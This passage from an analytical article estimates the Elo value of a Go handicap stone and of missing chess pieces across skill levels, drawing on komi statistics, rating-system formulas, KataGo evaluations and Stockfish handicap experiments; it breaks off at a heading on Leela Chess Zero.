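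These results also give the standard deviation of the final margins, which is the noise s in the model without draws. When a game is nearly even, one more point of komi changes the winner in a fraction 0.399/s of games. If that fraction is 3.1%, s is about 13 points.

A handicap stone worth 14 points is then 1.09 standard deviations, so Black would win 86% of games against an equal opponent. On the normal curve, this is about 310 rating points. In the *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, Labelle uses a simpler method, converting a score of 53.1% to 21.6 rating points and multiplying by 14 to get 302 for a stone. Labelle calls this a bold extrapolation, since it estimates the effect of fourteen points of komi from the effect of one.

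The result depends a lot on which data we use. The Nihon Ki-in's 1.8 percentage points imply a standard deviation of 22 points and a stone worth about 180 rating points. The average change in the Go4Go figures, 2.7 percentage points, implies a standard deviation of 15 points and a stone worth 275 rating points. The Nihon Ki-in estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, or 60 rating points for the stone, and has the advantage of coming from one country under one set of rules.

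Games at 7.5 komi mostly use Chinese rules, which count the score differently. According to *What is the "Strong bot based fair komi" for 19x19*, Black does one point worse under Japanese rules than under Chinese rules about half the time, and equally well otherwise. Moving from 6.5 under Japanese rules to 7.5 under Chinese rules would therefore set Black back only half a point on average. If that is right, the 3.1-point drop in the Go4Go data understates the effect of a full point of komi, unless differences between the players in each country caused part of the drop.

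Black's results can also change while komi stays the same. In Chinese professional games with a komi of 7.5, Black won 49.1% in 2021 and 53.4% in 2024, according to *Komi and winrate statistics* (2025). The contributor who collected the figures suspects that players have used AI programs to learn to play Black better. This rise is larger than the effect of a whole point of komi in the table, so comparing different periods is risky. With a komi of 6.5, Black's small advantage had disappeared by 2018, when macelee counted 49.67% wins for Black in 3,213 games, as reported in *The size of komi*.

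Players might also adjust their style to the komi, which would distort the calculation. Leaders often play safely and win by less than they could, while players who are behind take risks. Spight reported that Black's median lead in the 1970s games was the same with a komi of 4.5 as with 5.5, so the adjustment was probably small.

The same half point seems to matter more to stronger professionals. With a komi of 6.5, Black won 50.6% of all the Nihon Ki-in games, but 51.3% in the last stages of knockout tournaments and 51.6% in the final leagues. With a komi of 7.5, stronger players do better with White. Black won 43.7% of 254 games in China's top league in 2025, but about 54% in the third-tier league. If the fair komi is 7, Black gains half a point at 6.5 and White gains half a point at 7.5, and stronger players make better use of it. However, the top-league figure has a standard error of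 3 percentage points, and Black won 48.1% there in the previous season.

### Amateurs and strong programs

No comparable figure exists for amateurs. If a stone were worth 100 rating points to weak players, one point of komi would change Black's winning chances by 1 percentage point. Detecting that change at two standard errors would take about 20,000 games at each komi value.

In the discussion *AI komi* (ez4u, 2019), xela examined some 22,000 games between equally ranked players on an online Go server, all with a komi of 6.5. Black's median lead before komi was 10 points among dan players, 10 from 1 to 9 kyu, 6 from 10 to 19 kyu and 11 from 20 to 29 kyu. Among players of 30 kyu and below, White led by a median of 12. The data show no clear trend, and xela considered them very noisy, so it is unclear whether weak players gain as many points from moving first as strong players do. If weak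 players gain fewer, the first move is not quite a fixed handicap.

ez4u counted the results of 17.7 million games that the program Leela Zero played against itself with a komi of 7.5 while it learned Go from scratch. Black won more than two-thirds of the first million. White was slightly ahead in the second million, and White's share then kept growing as the program improved. The earliest results are unreliable because the untrained program sometimes lost by passing at absurd moments. The later trend fits the theory that if 7.5 is slightly too much, White should win more often as errors shrink.

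Fairbairn's *AI komi* gives Leela Zero's estimate of White's winning chances on the empty board as 57.3%. In Yakago's discussion, luigi cites 1,000 games between AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, of which White won 57.6%.

To convert this into the value of a stone, we need to know how many points White gains from the komi. Another program, KataGo, estimates White's lead at 1.2 points. The standard deviation of the margin would then be about 6 points, and a 14-point stone would be worth about 640 rating points. If the fair komi is 7, White gains only half a point, and the same calculation values a stone at more than 1,500 rating points.

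Changing the komi for the same program avoids this uncertainty. In *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, KataGo's estimate of Black's winning chances is about 49% at a komi of 6.5 and 77% at 0.5. This implies a standard deviation of 8 points and a stone worth about 510 rating points. KataGo's percentages forecast its own training games, so they may be inaccurate for matches under other conditions. But every version of the calculation gives a higher value for strong programs than the roughly 180 to 310 rating points for professionals.

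### Opening knowledge

The first move differs from a missing piece in that players may learn to use it or defend against it without making fewer mistakes later in the game. According to the blog post on grandmaster games, players rated above 2700 spend much more time preparing openings, which could by itself raise their draw rate. Wilson found that White's score in master games fell by 0.01 percentage points per year and attributed this to improvements in Black's openings.

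Results from Chess960, where memorised openings don't help, could separate the two effects. ChessBase reports that Stockfish gives White an average lead of 0.297 pawns across the 960 starting positions, nearly the same as in standard chess, and puts White ahead in 956 of them. If White's score in Chess960 also rose with rating and levelled off near the grandmaster level, opening preparation could not be the main reason for the pattern in standard chess.

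## Go rating data: what one handicap stone is worth from beginner to professional

Go ranks are meant to be one stone apart, so the results of games without a handicap between players of different ranks show how many Elo points a stone is worth. European tournament results put a stone at roughly 35 to 55 Elo points for players around 9 kyu, 60 to 110 around 1 dan, and 175 to 260 at 7 dan. Professional games put it at about 300. The rise is too large for errors in the data to explain, but the values for weaker players could easily be wrong by half.

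### The rating formulas

Go organisations had to decide what a stone was worth before they had much data. Pratesi's *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo* describes an early attempt in East Germany, where the Go commission adopted Elo's system in 1989. The commission kept the chess convention that a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 76% chance of winning, and found by trial that 100 points per rank best fitted the existing ranks. A stone was therefore worth 100 Elo points at every level.

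The European Go Federation (EGF) also spaces its ranks 100 points apart, with 1 dan at 2100, but its points are not Elo points. Under the older formula, which the European Go Database used from 1998, the weaker player's chance of winning an even game was

P = 1 / (1 + e^(D/a))

apart from a small correction to stop ratings from falling over time. D is the rating gap, and a depends on the weaker player's rating. It falls from 200 at 20 kyu to 70 at 7 dan, because stronger players play more consistently. A player facing someone one rank stronger therefore had a 38% chance at 20 kyu and a 19% chance at 7 dan. In Elo points, a stone was worth 17,372/a, which is 87 at 20 kyu and 248 at 7 dan.

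The EGF replaced this formula in April 2021. The current one appears in *skillratings 0.29.0*, a software library for calculating ratings, and gives each player a strength of

β = −7 × ln(3300 − rating)

The odds that player A beats player B are e^(β of A − β of B). They therefore depend only on how far each player is from a rating of 3300:

odds = ((3300 − weaker player's rating) / (3300 − stronger player's rating))^7

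| Even game | EGF ratings | Odds | Stronger player wins | Elo points per stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kyu against 15 kyu | 700 and 600 | (2700/2600)^7 = 1.30 | 56.6% | 46 |
| 2 dan against 1 dan | 2200 and 2100 | (1200/1100)^7 = 1.84 | 64.8% | 106 |
| 7 dan against 6 dan | 2700 and 2600 | (700/600)^7 = 2.94 | 74.6% | 187 |

A stone is worth four times as much at 6 dan as at 15 kyu, because 100 points is a larger share of the stronger player's distance to a rating of 3300. That rating corresponds to 13 dan, which *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020* (gennan, 2020) roughly equates with perfect play. Gennan is the forum name of Dave de Vos, who did the analysis behind the new formula.

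On the Elo scale, the value of a stone doubles every 843 points under the EGF's formula. Labelle's chess curve has the same exponential form, with the value of a pawn doubling every 707 points. The noise model predicts this form if players' errors shrink in proportion as they improve. Other curves might fit the Go results equally well, so the resemblance supports the model only modestly.

The American Go Association (AGA) gives a handicap stone nearly the same rating value at every skill level. Labelle puts that value at about 270 Elo points, which would mean that a 14 kyu player beats a 15 kyu player 83% of the time. Labelle considers this clearly too high for weak players.

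*Rating System Math*, from the online Go server KGS, gives player A's chance of beating player B as 1 / (1 + e^(k × (B's rank − A's rank))), where k changes with the players' strength. Labelle converts KGS's k of 0.85, used from 30 to 5 kyu, to 148 Elo points per stone, and its k of 1.3, used from 2 dan upward, to 226. For another server, Pandanet, Labelle inferred about 50 points per stone from how many rating points players gain and lose. Labelle's own Go curve gives the same value near 4 kyu, the typical strength of Pandanet's players, so a constant of 50 may suit the average game there.

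The Online Go Server (OGS) uses Glicko-2, a relative of the Elo system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. According to OGS's *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021), it converts ratings to ranks with

rank = 23.15 × ln(rating / 525)

where a rank of 0 means 30 kyu and 30 means 1 dan. Going up one rank multiplies the rating by 1.044, so the ranks get wider as players improve. A 15 kyu player has a rating of about 1,000 and needs 44 more points for the next rank. A 1 dan player has about 1,920 and needs 85.

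| Formula | 15 kyu | 1 dan | 6 dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGF, older | 99 | 174 | 232 |
| EGF, current | 46 | 106 | 187 |
| AGA | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| KGS | 148 | 148 to 226 | 226 |
| Pandanet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| OGS | 44 | 85 | 105 |

A given rank does not mean exactly the same strength in each organisation. OGS expected its 1 dan to be about 0.7 stones weaker than the EGF's and 0.8 stones stronger than the AGA's. But a difference of one rank changes the EGF's value at 1 dan by only about 10 points, so these mismatches cannot explain why the formulas disagree so much. The 20 ranks from 15 kyu to 6 dan span about 1,640 Elo points under the current EGF formula and 5,400 under the AGA's.

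### European even games

Labelle compared the formulas with the EGF's results from 2006 to 2015 and found that neither the AGA's constant nor the older EGF curve fitted. The EGF curve rose too little with rank, so Labelle drew a steeper one by hand, using these results and estimates from other sources. Labelle did not try to match the results exactly, because errors in ratings should make the measured values too low.

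gennan (2017), in *Revised European go ratings*, found the same problem around 1 dan. Under the older formula, a player rated 2100 should have won 71% of even games against opponents rated 2000 and 26% against opponents rated 2200. The actual figures were about 60% and 35%. These make a stone worth 70 Elo points in the first case and 108 in the second, compared with the 156 and 182 that the formula implied. The current formula predicts 64% and 35%, which is much closer.

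*Analysis on pro game winning probabilities* (Ootakamoku, 2013) lists how often European players, over a wider range of ranks, beat someone two stones weaker. The last column gives the value the current EGF formula assigns to the same pairing.

| Stronger player | Win rate | Elo points per stone | Current EGF formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kyu | 60% | 35 | 55 |
| 5 kyu | 62% | 42 | 68 |
| 1 dan | 67% | 60 | 94 |
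| 4 dan | 77% | 105 | 122 |
| 7 dan | 92.5% | 218 | 175 |

The measured value of a stone rises sixfold from 9 kyu to 7 dan, while the formula's value rises only threefold. Part of the difference probably comes from how tournaments pair players. Most European events use the McMahon system, in which higher-ranked players start with more points and players meet opponents with similar scores. HermanHiddema explained that a 2 kyu player usually meets a 1 dan player only after winning two more games than that opponent. The 2 kyu player is then probably stronger than their rank, and the 1 dan player weaker, so the 1 dan player wins less often than their ranks would suggest.

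This bias mostly disappears above 3 dan, because the strongest players usually start on equal scores whatever their rank, so it lowers the measured value of a stone for weaker players and exaggerates how much that value rises with skill. The EGF's formula also has a different basis, because the commission that designed it sorted games by rating difference instead of rank difference.

The value of a stone at 7 dan also depends on how far apart the players are. Players of this rank beat opponents one, two and three stones weaker in 82%, 92.5% and 97.1% of games, which works out to 263, 218 and 203 Elo points per stone. A decline is expected if stones are worth less at lower ranks, because a wider gap extends further into those ranks.

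The value of a stone for strong amateurs is still uncertain. The European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020) put a 5 dan player's chance of beating someone one rank stronger at around 20%, which makes a stone worth 241 points. The formula the EGF adopted the next year gives 28%, or 162 points. For 30 kyu players, the commission said the chance approaches 50%, which would make a stone worth almost nothing.

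### Beginners and the 20 kyu floor

The European results Labelle used are strange below about 12 kyu. He blames the lowest possible rank, which was then 20 kyu, because the database recorded all weaker players at that rank, even those who were really 30 kyu.

A contributor to gennan's discussion described how the 20 kyu rating floor inflated ratings in children's tournaments. A 20 kyu player might give a 30 kyu player nine stones and win, which is an ordinary result. But the database treated the loser as a 20 kyu player with nine stones, equivalent to about 11 kyu, so the winner gained far too many points. The commission found that the floor distorted ratings up to about 17 kyu, and gennan puts seven-year-old beginners at around 40 kyu.

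The problem may extend to higher ranks. In Sensei's Library's *Probability of Win* (2020), the developer of a 2010 model of even games reported that it no longer fitted well. Results had once followed the expected pattern down to 16 kyu, but now departed from it at 8 kyu and below. Over the same period, the share of players below 12 kyu had doubled to about 30%.

The EGF lowered the floor to 30 kyu in 2021, but according to the European Go Database (*The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*), it could not correct the ranks recorded earlier. The value of 46 points at 15 kyu therefore depends heavily on the shape of the formula. The low value at 9 kyu is better supported, although the newer results cast some doubt on it too.

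### How errors in ratings flatten the curve

If some players' ratings are wrong, the favourite will win less often than the true difference in skill would produce. A post in the forum discussion *New EGF algorithm implemented* gives an invented example. Suppose players rated 200 points below their opponents win 20% of their games, but one game in five is really between equals. The weaker player then wins only 12.5% of the other games. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 338 Elo points, but the overall rate of 20% corresponds to only 241.

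The same contributor later simulated the EGF's system. At 1 kyu, the random error in a rating had a standard deviation of 44 points, which barely affected the win rates. The standard deviation can also be estimated as roughly √(K × a / 2), where K is the number of points at stake in a game and a is the rating gap that multiplies the odds of winning by e. With the EGF's current values, this gives about 43 points at 1 kyu and 111 points at 15 kyu. Even the larger error would flatten the curve by only a few percent, because a 100-point gap has so little effect on games at 15 kyu.

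This calculation assumes that players' skill stays constant. Rating errors can be much larger for children who improve quickly, people returning after several years and visitors who enter at the wrong rank. The contributor guessed that a fifth of players between 4 kyu and 4 dan had ratings that were off by more than 150 points. If the proportion is higher among weaker players, the true rise in the value of a stone is smaller than the measured rise.

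The rating formula also affects the ratings that researchers use to test it. gennan calculated that under the older formula, a 2100 player lost an average of 2.6 points per game against 2000-rated opponents, because they won 60% of the time instead of the predicted 71%. If nothing else happened, players' ratings would move closer together until the results matched the formula, and 100 points would then represent more than one stone.

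In gennan's view, self-declared ranks prevent this. Newcomers enter the system at the rank they choose, and anyone who has improved by at least two ranks can have their rating reset. Players generally know their rank from handicap games, so these entries and resets keep the ratings close to the intended 100 points per stone.

### Results of handicap games

Win rates in even games give the value of a stone only if players one rank apart differ by one stone. Handicap games test this directly. gennan found that European players won close to half of these games when the handicap matched the rating gap, at all ratings and with all numbers of stones. The data are sparse and noisy, especially for games with far too many or too few stones. In the middle kyu ranks, where the data are most plentiful, a stone was worth 100 EGF points, give or take about 10, over 20 years.

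In *Revised European go ratings*, Pio2001 reported that some French players thought five stones were too many for a difference of five ranks. gennan replied that French clubs promote improving players slowly, so one stone might correspond to 115 points there, which would make five ranks only about 4.3 stones. But 115 was a guess, and the database probably has too few French handicap games to check it.

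OGS has many more handicap games. OGS's *2020 Rating and rank tweaks and analysis* (2020) used 9.08 million games between players with settled ratings, on boards of all sizes and with handicaps that suited the players' ranks. The table shows how often Black, the weaker player, won on the full 19 by 19 board. "One stone" means that Black moved first without the usual komi.

| Rank | One stone | Two stones | Three stones |
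|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 21 kyu | 40.9% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
| 20 to 16 kyu | 42.4% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 15 to 11 kyu | 43.5% | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| 10 to 6 kyu | 45.0% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| 5 to 1 kyu | 44.8% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| 1 to 5 dan | 42.6% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 6 dan and above | 54.1% (181 games) | 70.0% (50 games) | 76.9% (26 games) |

Black should win slightly less than half of these games, because each handicap is half a stone less than the gap in ranks. Under the current EGF formula, Black should win about 46% at 10 kyu and 42% at 1 dan. In games with a one-stone handicap, Black won 45.0% and 42.6% in the corresponding bands.

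The rest of the table agrees less well. Dan players who took two or three stones won 47.5% of their games, which suggests that their ranks were slightly less than a stone apart. Below 20 kyu, Black won only about 41%, although half a stone should hardly matter to players who make such large mistakes. A rank at that level was probably worth more than one stone, and OGS judged its rank formula inadequate for weaker players.

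The high scores in the last row come from fast games. In blitz, players ranked 6 dan and above won 65% of their games with one stone, 76% with two and 89% with three. In slower games they won 39.5% with one stone, and only 17 games used two or three stones. A few players with inaccurate ranks could have produced these results, so the results do not show that handicaps fail at high dan level.

Larger handicaps seem to work reasonably well, since Black's win rate stayed fairly flat as the number of stones increased, apart from a dip at nine. After OGS changed its rank formula in 2021, Black won about 43.3% of the time across the great majority of handicap games. OGS gives the EGF's figure for one stone as 42% to 43%.

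Results pooled over many years can hide changes in the ranks. In the Sensei's Library analysis of European handicap games from 1996 to 2018, Black's expected win rate at full handicap was 45%, whatever the players' ranks. The actual win rates at 15, 13 and 10 kyu varied substantially over time, so a rank at these levels may have been worth more or less than a stone in different years.

### How many points is a stone worth?

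Traditional handicaps do not add up because the "one-stone" handicap is worth only half a stone. antti (2020), in *Table: Values of handicap stone settings*, gives an example with three players. If A and B have an even game at one stone, and B and C do too, the difference between A and C is twice 6.5 points, or 13. But a two-stone handicap is worth one and a half moves, or 19.5 points, so C would receive 6.5 points too many.

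KataGo can estimate how large each handicap is. For the third column of the table, antti adjusted White's komi until KataGo evaluated the game as even. The last column, from *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, shows KataGo's estimate of Black's lead with a komi of half a point for White.

| Handicap stones | Free moves | Fair komi | Black's estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 21.5 | 18.4 |
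| 3 | 2.5 | 35 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 51.5 | 47.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 64 | 59.9 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 79.5 | 72.8 |
| 7 | 6.5 | 92 | 83.8 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 108 | 96.0 |
| 9 | 8.5 | 122.5 | 107.3 |

By the fair-komi method, each free move is worth 14.0 to 14.7 points on average, whether Black has two stones or nine. Later stones show no trend towards being worth more, although some players had expected one because White has less room to manoeuvre. The value added by each stone varies slightly with its position. The fourth stone, for example, adds 16.5 points because it takes the last empty corner.

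The estimated leads are less reliable for large handicaps, which were rare in KataGo's training. KataGo estimated that Black was 110.7 points ahead with nine stones, but its evaluation still favored Black after antti gave White a komi of 110. The fair komi turned out to be about 12 points higher. A commenter on the table cited a 1969 book that valued nine stones at about 140 points, based on games that professionals played out, so the true figure for humans may be even higher.

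Because each stone adds nearly the same number of points, the noise model can be used to estimate how much luck and error affect the final margin. At 14 points per stone, the current EGF formula implies a standard deviation of about 87 points at 15 kyu, 38 at 1 dan and 21 at 6 dan. Komi results among professionals implied a standard deviation of 13 to 22 points. The 15 kyu figure is about six times the value of a stone, which is why a one-stone handicap has little effect on who wins at that level.

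### Professionals and the AlphaGo figures

Professional ranks are a poor guide to the value of a stone. The European Go Database originally set a 1 dan professional equal to a 7 dan amateur and spaced the professional ranks 30 points apart, which puts a 9 dan professional 2.4 stones above a 1 dan. Under the current formula, the 9 dan should win 97% of even games between them.

Actual professional ranks don't predict results nearly so well. In *The strength differences between professional levels is...*, a forum discussion by Uberdude, hyperpape and ez4u, contributors explained that Japanese professionals never lose a rank, even if they become weaker. On average, their ratings stop rising at about age 30 and fall faster after 40. One young 2 dan, Kyo Kagen, had an 83% chance of beating the average 9 dan.

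Ootakamoku avoided relying on ranks by looking for professionals who had played each other several times at different handicaps. In older matches, the two players often took turns playing Black without komi. Playing Black without komi is worth half a stone, so each switch changed the handicap by one full stone. From such games in the GoGoD collection, Ootakamoku estimated that a professional one stone stronger would win 85.8% of even games, which makes a stone worth 312 Elo points. This is just above the range of 180 to 310 points from komi results. The same method gave 80.7%, or 249 points, for high-dan players on KGS.

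The professional estimate depends on knowing the conditions of each game. Ootakamoku's first attempt gave 95.6%, or 535 points, because the program treated old games without komi as if White had moved first.

Labelle also collected values from the 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol that year. In a figure comparing Elo ratings with KGS ranks, the axis implies about 160 points per stone, but the caption gives 230. A speaker in a talk about AlphaGo equated one stone with a winning chance of about 75%, or 191 points.

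The paper's results for three older programs, CrazyStone, Zen and Pachi, allow a more direct estimate. Each program received four stones while White kept the komi, an advantage of three free moves. Labelle divided the resulting gains in Elo rating by three and found 187 points per stone for play between about 6 and 10 dan on KGS, and 153 between 2 and 6 dan. These programs were much weaker than today's, so their results can be grouped with those of strong amateurs and professionals. A stone was worth about 20% more in the stronger group, although the AlphaGo team said that one constant value worked at all levels.

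## Engine experiments: removing pieces from programs of different strength

Chess programs can play far more handicap games than people can, and an experimenter can choose how strong they are. In one large experiment, weak settings of a program lost more rating points from a missing piece than middling settings did. This trend is contrary to Kaufman's estimates over part of the range.

### Hintze's experiment

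*Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (Hintze, 2022) examines which pieces a stronger player should remove to make a game fair. There were too few human odds games to analyse, so Hintze had the engine Stockfish 11 play against itself. He varied its strength by changing its search depth (roughly the number of half-moves it looks ahead) from 1 to 20.

At each depth, Stockfish played with the full set of pieces and with 20 reduced sets. The handicaps ranged from a missing pawn to a missing queen, bishop and knight. This made 420 set-ups. Each played 18 games against every other, nine with each colour, for a total of about 1.6 million games. Every game started from a random Chess960 position.

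Larger handicaps generally caused larger Elo losses, but the loss from each handicap depended strongly on the search depth. Weak and strong settings both lost more than middling ones, and the shallowest settings lost the most. Kaufman's 2008 estimates for a knight rise from 400 points at an average rating of 1600 to 600 at 2100, whereas the loss in Hintze's experiments falls over the same range of ratings.

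Hintze found this counter-intuitive, because a strong player should be better at using an extra piece. He offered two partial explanations. The Elo scale may exaggerate differences at both ends of the range, and engines at deep settings draw more games, against a wider range of opponents. Draws could explain why the rating loss from removing a pawn shrinks at deeper settings, but they are unlikely to explain the same trend for a queen.

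### From game results to Elo ratings

Hintze converted the results to ratings in several steps, and the trend may depend on them. The first was a simulated tournament in which all 420 set-ups started with a rating of 1200. The simulation picked two set-ups, drew a result at random from their 18 real games, and adjusted both ratings slightly. It repeated this ten million times.

The ratings ran from below −5000 to as high as 40,000. If one set-up had won all 18 games against another, it also won every simulated game between them, and each win pushed their ratings further apart. Hintze then paired only set-ups rated within 400 points of each other, which narrowed the range to roughly −2000 to 5000. He ran the simulation 50 times and averaged the ratings.

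The averages are less precise than they look, because all 50 runs drew on the same 18 games per pairing, and averaging them removed only the randomness of the simulation, not that of the games. The 400-point limit also discarded the most lopsided results, so the distance between the top and bottom of the scale depends on a long chain of comparisons between neighbours.

Next, Hintze linked this scale to ordinary ratings. Stockfish has settings that imitate ratings between 1400 and 2800. Hintze had the 20 set-ups, with all their pieces, play 200-game matches against eight of these settings to find the depth that matched each rating. This worked for depths 2 to 12, and Hintze used a straight line to estimate the rest. The resulting ratings rise from 1614 at depth 1 to 3332 at depth 20, an average gain of 90 points per step.

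Hintze fitted a seventh-degree polynomial that converted the tournament ratings of the 20 full-set players into their corrected ratings, then used it to correct the ratings of the 400 handicapped set-ups.

A seventh-degree polynomial has eight coefficients, so it can follow 20 points closely, but it usually rises or falls steeply outside their range. The lowest of those points is for the depth-1 player with all its pieces. Depth-1 players missing a piece should be weaker still, as should somewhat deeper players with large handicaps. Their ratings are therefore extrapolated beyond the data, and this is where Hintze reports the largest losses. The scale on his graph of losses runs to 4,000 points for players rated below 2500. A loss of that size would put a handicapped player below −1500, although the weakest opponent in the calibration was rated 1400.

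The rating losses at the top of the range look too small. For players above 2500, the scale ends at 1,600 points, even though the handicaps include a missing queen, bishop and knight. A depth-20 Stockfish without those three pieces would then be rated at least about 1,700, level with a depth-2 Stockfish that has all its pieces. That seems unlikely, because even a shallow engine should win with so much extra material. The 18 games between the two set-ups would settle the question, but Hintze doesn't report individual results.

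He reports another odd result, that removing a bishop and a pawn lowered the program's rating more than removing a rook. The beginner's count gives 4 points for a bishop and a pawn and 5 for a rook. The engine evaluations in Kaufman's 2024 table are much closer, at 3.52 pawns for a knight and a pawn and 3.70 for a rook, so the result is less surprising than it looks and needn't be evidence against the method.

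### Why a shallow engine doesn't play like a beginner

Even with a perfect conversion, the trend might have differed from Kaufman's, because a shallow engine makes different mistakes from a weak human. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the search depth isn't a strict limit. The engine follows important moves, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth and drops most other moves early. It also follows sequences of captures until the position is quiet. A depth-1 Stockfish therefore recaptures when it should and rarely leaves a piece where the opponent can take it for free. It loses to deeper settings because it misses threats and plans that take several moves.

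Human players rated 1600 sometimes give away a piece. In the noise model, a player's rating reflects how much they lose through errors on average, while the value of a handicap depends on how much this loss varies from game to game. A player who plays well in most games but loses a rook in every third game could have the same rating as one who plays slightly inaccurately throughout. A missing knight would be a bigger handicap for the second player, because the opponent is less likely to lose a piece in return.

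Hintze's settings also add no randomness. At each depth, Stockfish always plays the move it evaluates as best, so the games differ mainly because of their starting positions. If the noise is small at every depth, there is no reason to expect a missing piece to be worth more rating points as the depth increases.

This explains why a handicap's rating value doesn't rise with playing strength as it does for people, but not why it falls. Draws could explain the fall for small handicaps, but the polynomial is a more likely cause for large handicaps at shallow depths.

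The most reliable part of the experiment is probably the comparison of small handicaps at middling depths, where the ratings stay within the range of the full-set players. It supports Hintze's more general conclusion that the number of rating points lost from a missing piece varies between players. The size of the losses at shallow depths is much less certain, and so is the claim that losses are greater at both shallow and deep settings than at middling ones. Hintze called the results a "well-informed hypothesis" and suggested repeating the experiment with other engines.

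A simpler experiment could avoid most of these problems. For each search depth, one could remove a knight from Stockfish and find the depth at which Stockfish with all its pieces scores 50% against it. The difference between the two depths would show how many steps of depth offset the missing knight, and only the players with all their pieces would need a rating scale.

### Knight odds between different engines

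In Hintze's experiment, the same program always plays both sides. In June 2020, the chess programmer Ed Schröder instead had Stockfish 11 give a knight to five older engines. Kaufman (2020) analysed the results with Schröder and another programmer, Chris Whittington, in *Stockfish Handicap Matches*. The ratings below come from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where Stockfish 11 was rated 3537. The last column shows the rating gap at which each match would have been even.

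| Receiver | CCRL rating | Receiver's score | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin | 2646 | 53.8% | 917 |
| ProDeo 2.2 | 2770 | 52.5% | 784 |
| Fruit 2.3 | 2783 | 42.3% | 700 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2684 | 33.0% | 730 |
| Ruffian 2 | 2608 | 31.5% | 794 |

Stockfish scored 57.4% over the 1,000 games, and Kaufman put the break-even rating at roughly 2750, so the knight was worth about 790 rating points. Komodo 14, another top engine, scored 60.9% against the same five opponents.

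Each match had 200 games and a margin of error of about 45 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Benjamin and Fruit 2.3. Benjamin, a version of ProDeo that plays more gambits, scored slightly higher than ProDeo despite being rated 124 points lower. Schröder suggested that playing style was the reason.

Schröder also tested three engines from a pool rated around 2900. Stockfish scored between 40% and 46% against them, depending on the time limit. Its score of 40.3% at the longest of the three time limits implies a break-even rating of about 2830 and a knight worth around 700 points. As the time limit increased, cheng4's score rose from 64% to 73% and Bobcat's from 61% to 70%, but Crafty's fell from 40% to 28% and then rose to 36%.

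These values are higher than the 600 points Kaufman gave for his own games against 1800-rated students, but far lower than the formulas for human players predict for engines. The average rating of Stockfish and a break-even opponent is about 3140. At that level, Labelle's curve values three pawns at around 1,740 points, and Kaufman's squared rule values a knight at 1,230. CCRL and human ratings are only loosely comparable, and frequent draws between strong engines may have compressed the CCRL scale. Even so, a knight worth 700 to 800 points is hard to reconcile with a value that doubles every 707 rating points up to this level.

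Stockfish played with its default "contempt" setting, which controls how strongly it avoids draws against weaker opponents. Kaufman expected both Stockfish and Komodo to score better with a high setting. That would raise the break-even rating and lower the knight's rating value even further.

He also tried the equal-opponents method, with Komodo 14 playing both sides of 1,000 very fast games. The side without a knight won one game, drew one and lost 998. By the Elo formula, this makes the knight worth about 1,130 points. Whittington objected that such extreme scores don't convert into meaningful ratings. If the side without a knight had scored 3 points instead of 1.5, the knight's value would have been about 1,010, and with half a point it would have been 1,320.

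All of these figures are still well above the 790 points from the matches with older engines. The noise model predicts a difference in this direction, because the older engines make more errors than Komodo. Kaufman thought shared knowledge also mattered, since it is harder to give a handicap to an opponent who knows everything you know.

He wondered whether some of the older programs lacked the rule that a player who is ahead should trade pieces. Whittington replied that most engines follow it automatically, because they value pieces differently in the middlegame and the endgame. The side without the knight has to keep the position complicated, and he thought Stockfish might be good at that.

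Kaufman wanted to find an engine that plays as well when receiving knight odds as a strong human with the same rating, so that he could predict matches against grandmasters by simulation. He concluded that ordinary engines weren't suitable, though weakened versions of Stockfish might be. Since the side giving odds was always a top engine, the matches can't show how the knight's value changes over a wide range of strength. But like Hintze's experiment, they indicate that a rating alone doesn't determine the value of a missing piece.

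### Stockfish's definition of a pawn

In November 2022, Stockfish's developers redefined an evaluation of +1.00 as the advantage from which the engine wins 50% of its games against itself. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces their explanation that evaluations no longer had a fixed relation to the value of a pawn after Stockfish switched to a neural network. A 50% chance of winning corresponded to an evaluation of 1.13 in June 2020 and 1.67 by July 2022.

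The engine calculates the chances of winning (W) and losing (L) from two logistic curves. If x is the evaluation, then

W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/s))

L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + x)/s))

and the rest of the games are draws. The spread, s, measures how much the results vary. These curves are the noise model with a draw margin of one unit and a logistic distribution in place of the normal one.

The developers update s from test games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives s as 0.199, based on 109 million positions from about two million games. With this value, the predicted draw rate at 0.00 is 98.7%. An advantage of +0.50 gives an expected score of 53.7%, worth 26 rating points. At +1.00, half the games are wins and nearly all the others are draws, so the expected score is 75%, worth 191 points. At +2.00, it is 99.7%, worth about 990 points.

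The 191-point figure equals the noise model's limit for an advantage on the border between a draw and a win. Stockfish defines +1.00 as that border, so the rating value of +1.00 stays at 191 points as long as the engine almost never loses from there, however strong later versions become. The scale therefore cannot be used to test whether a fixed amount of material gains value with skill. That would require tracking how the evaluation of a real missing pawn changes, but the neural network's own scale changes too. In the September 2026 update, an old evaluation of 0.78 became 1.00 without any change in how the engine played.

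The predicted draw rate at an evaluation of 0.00 was 99.1% in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230622-0817* (2023) and 99.0% in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025). According to Stockfish's FAQ, this rate should approach 100% as engines improve. The small decline since 2023 doesn't contradict this, because the developers switched from fitting the model to positions at move 32 to fitting it to positions with a certain amount of material on the board.

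The FAQ also warns that the percentages apply only when Stockfish plays an equally strong opponent, in games of one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Against weak opponents, the engine can win even from a negative evaluation. The forum discussion *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* began after a user noticed that Stockfish's curve is much steeper than the one Lichess uses for human players.

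### Leela Chess Zero's strength setting

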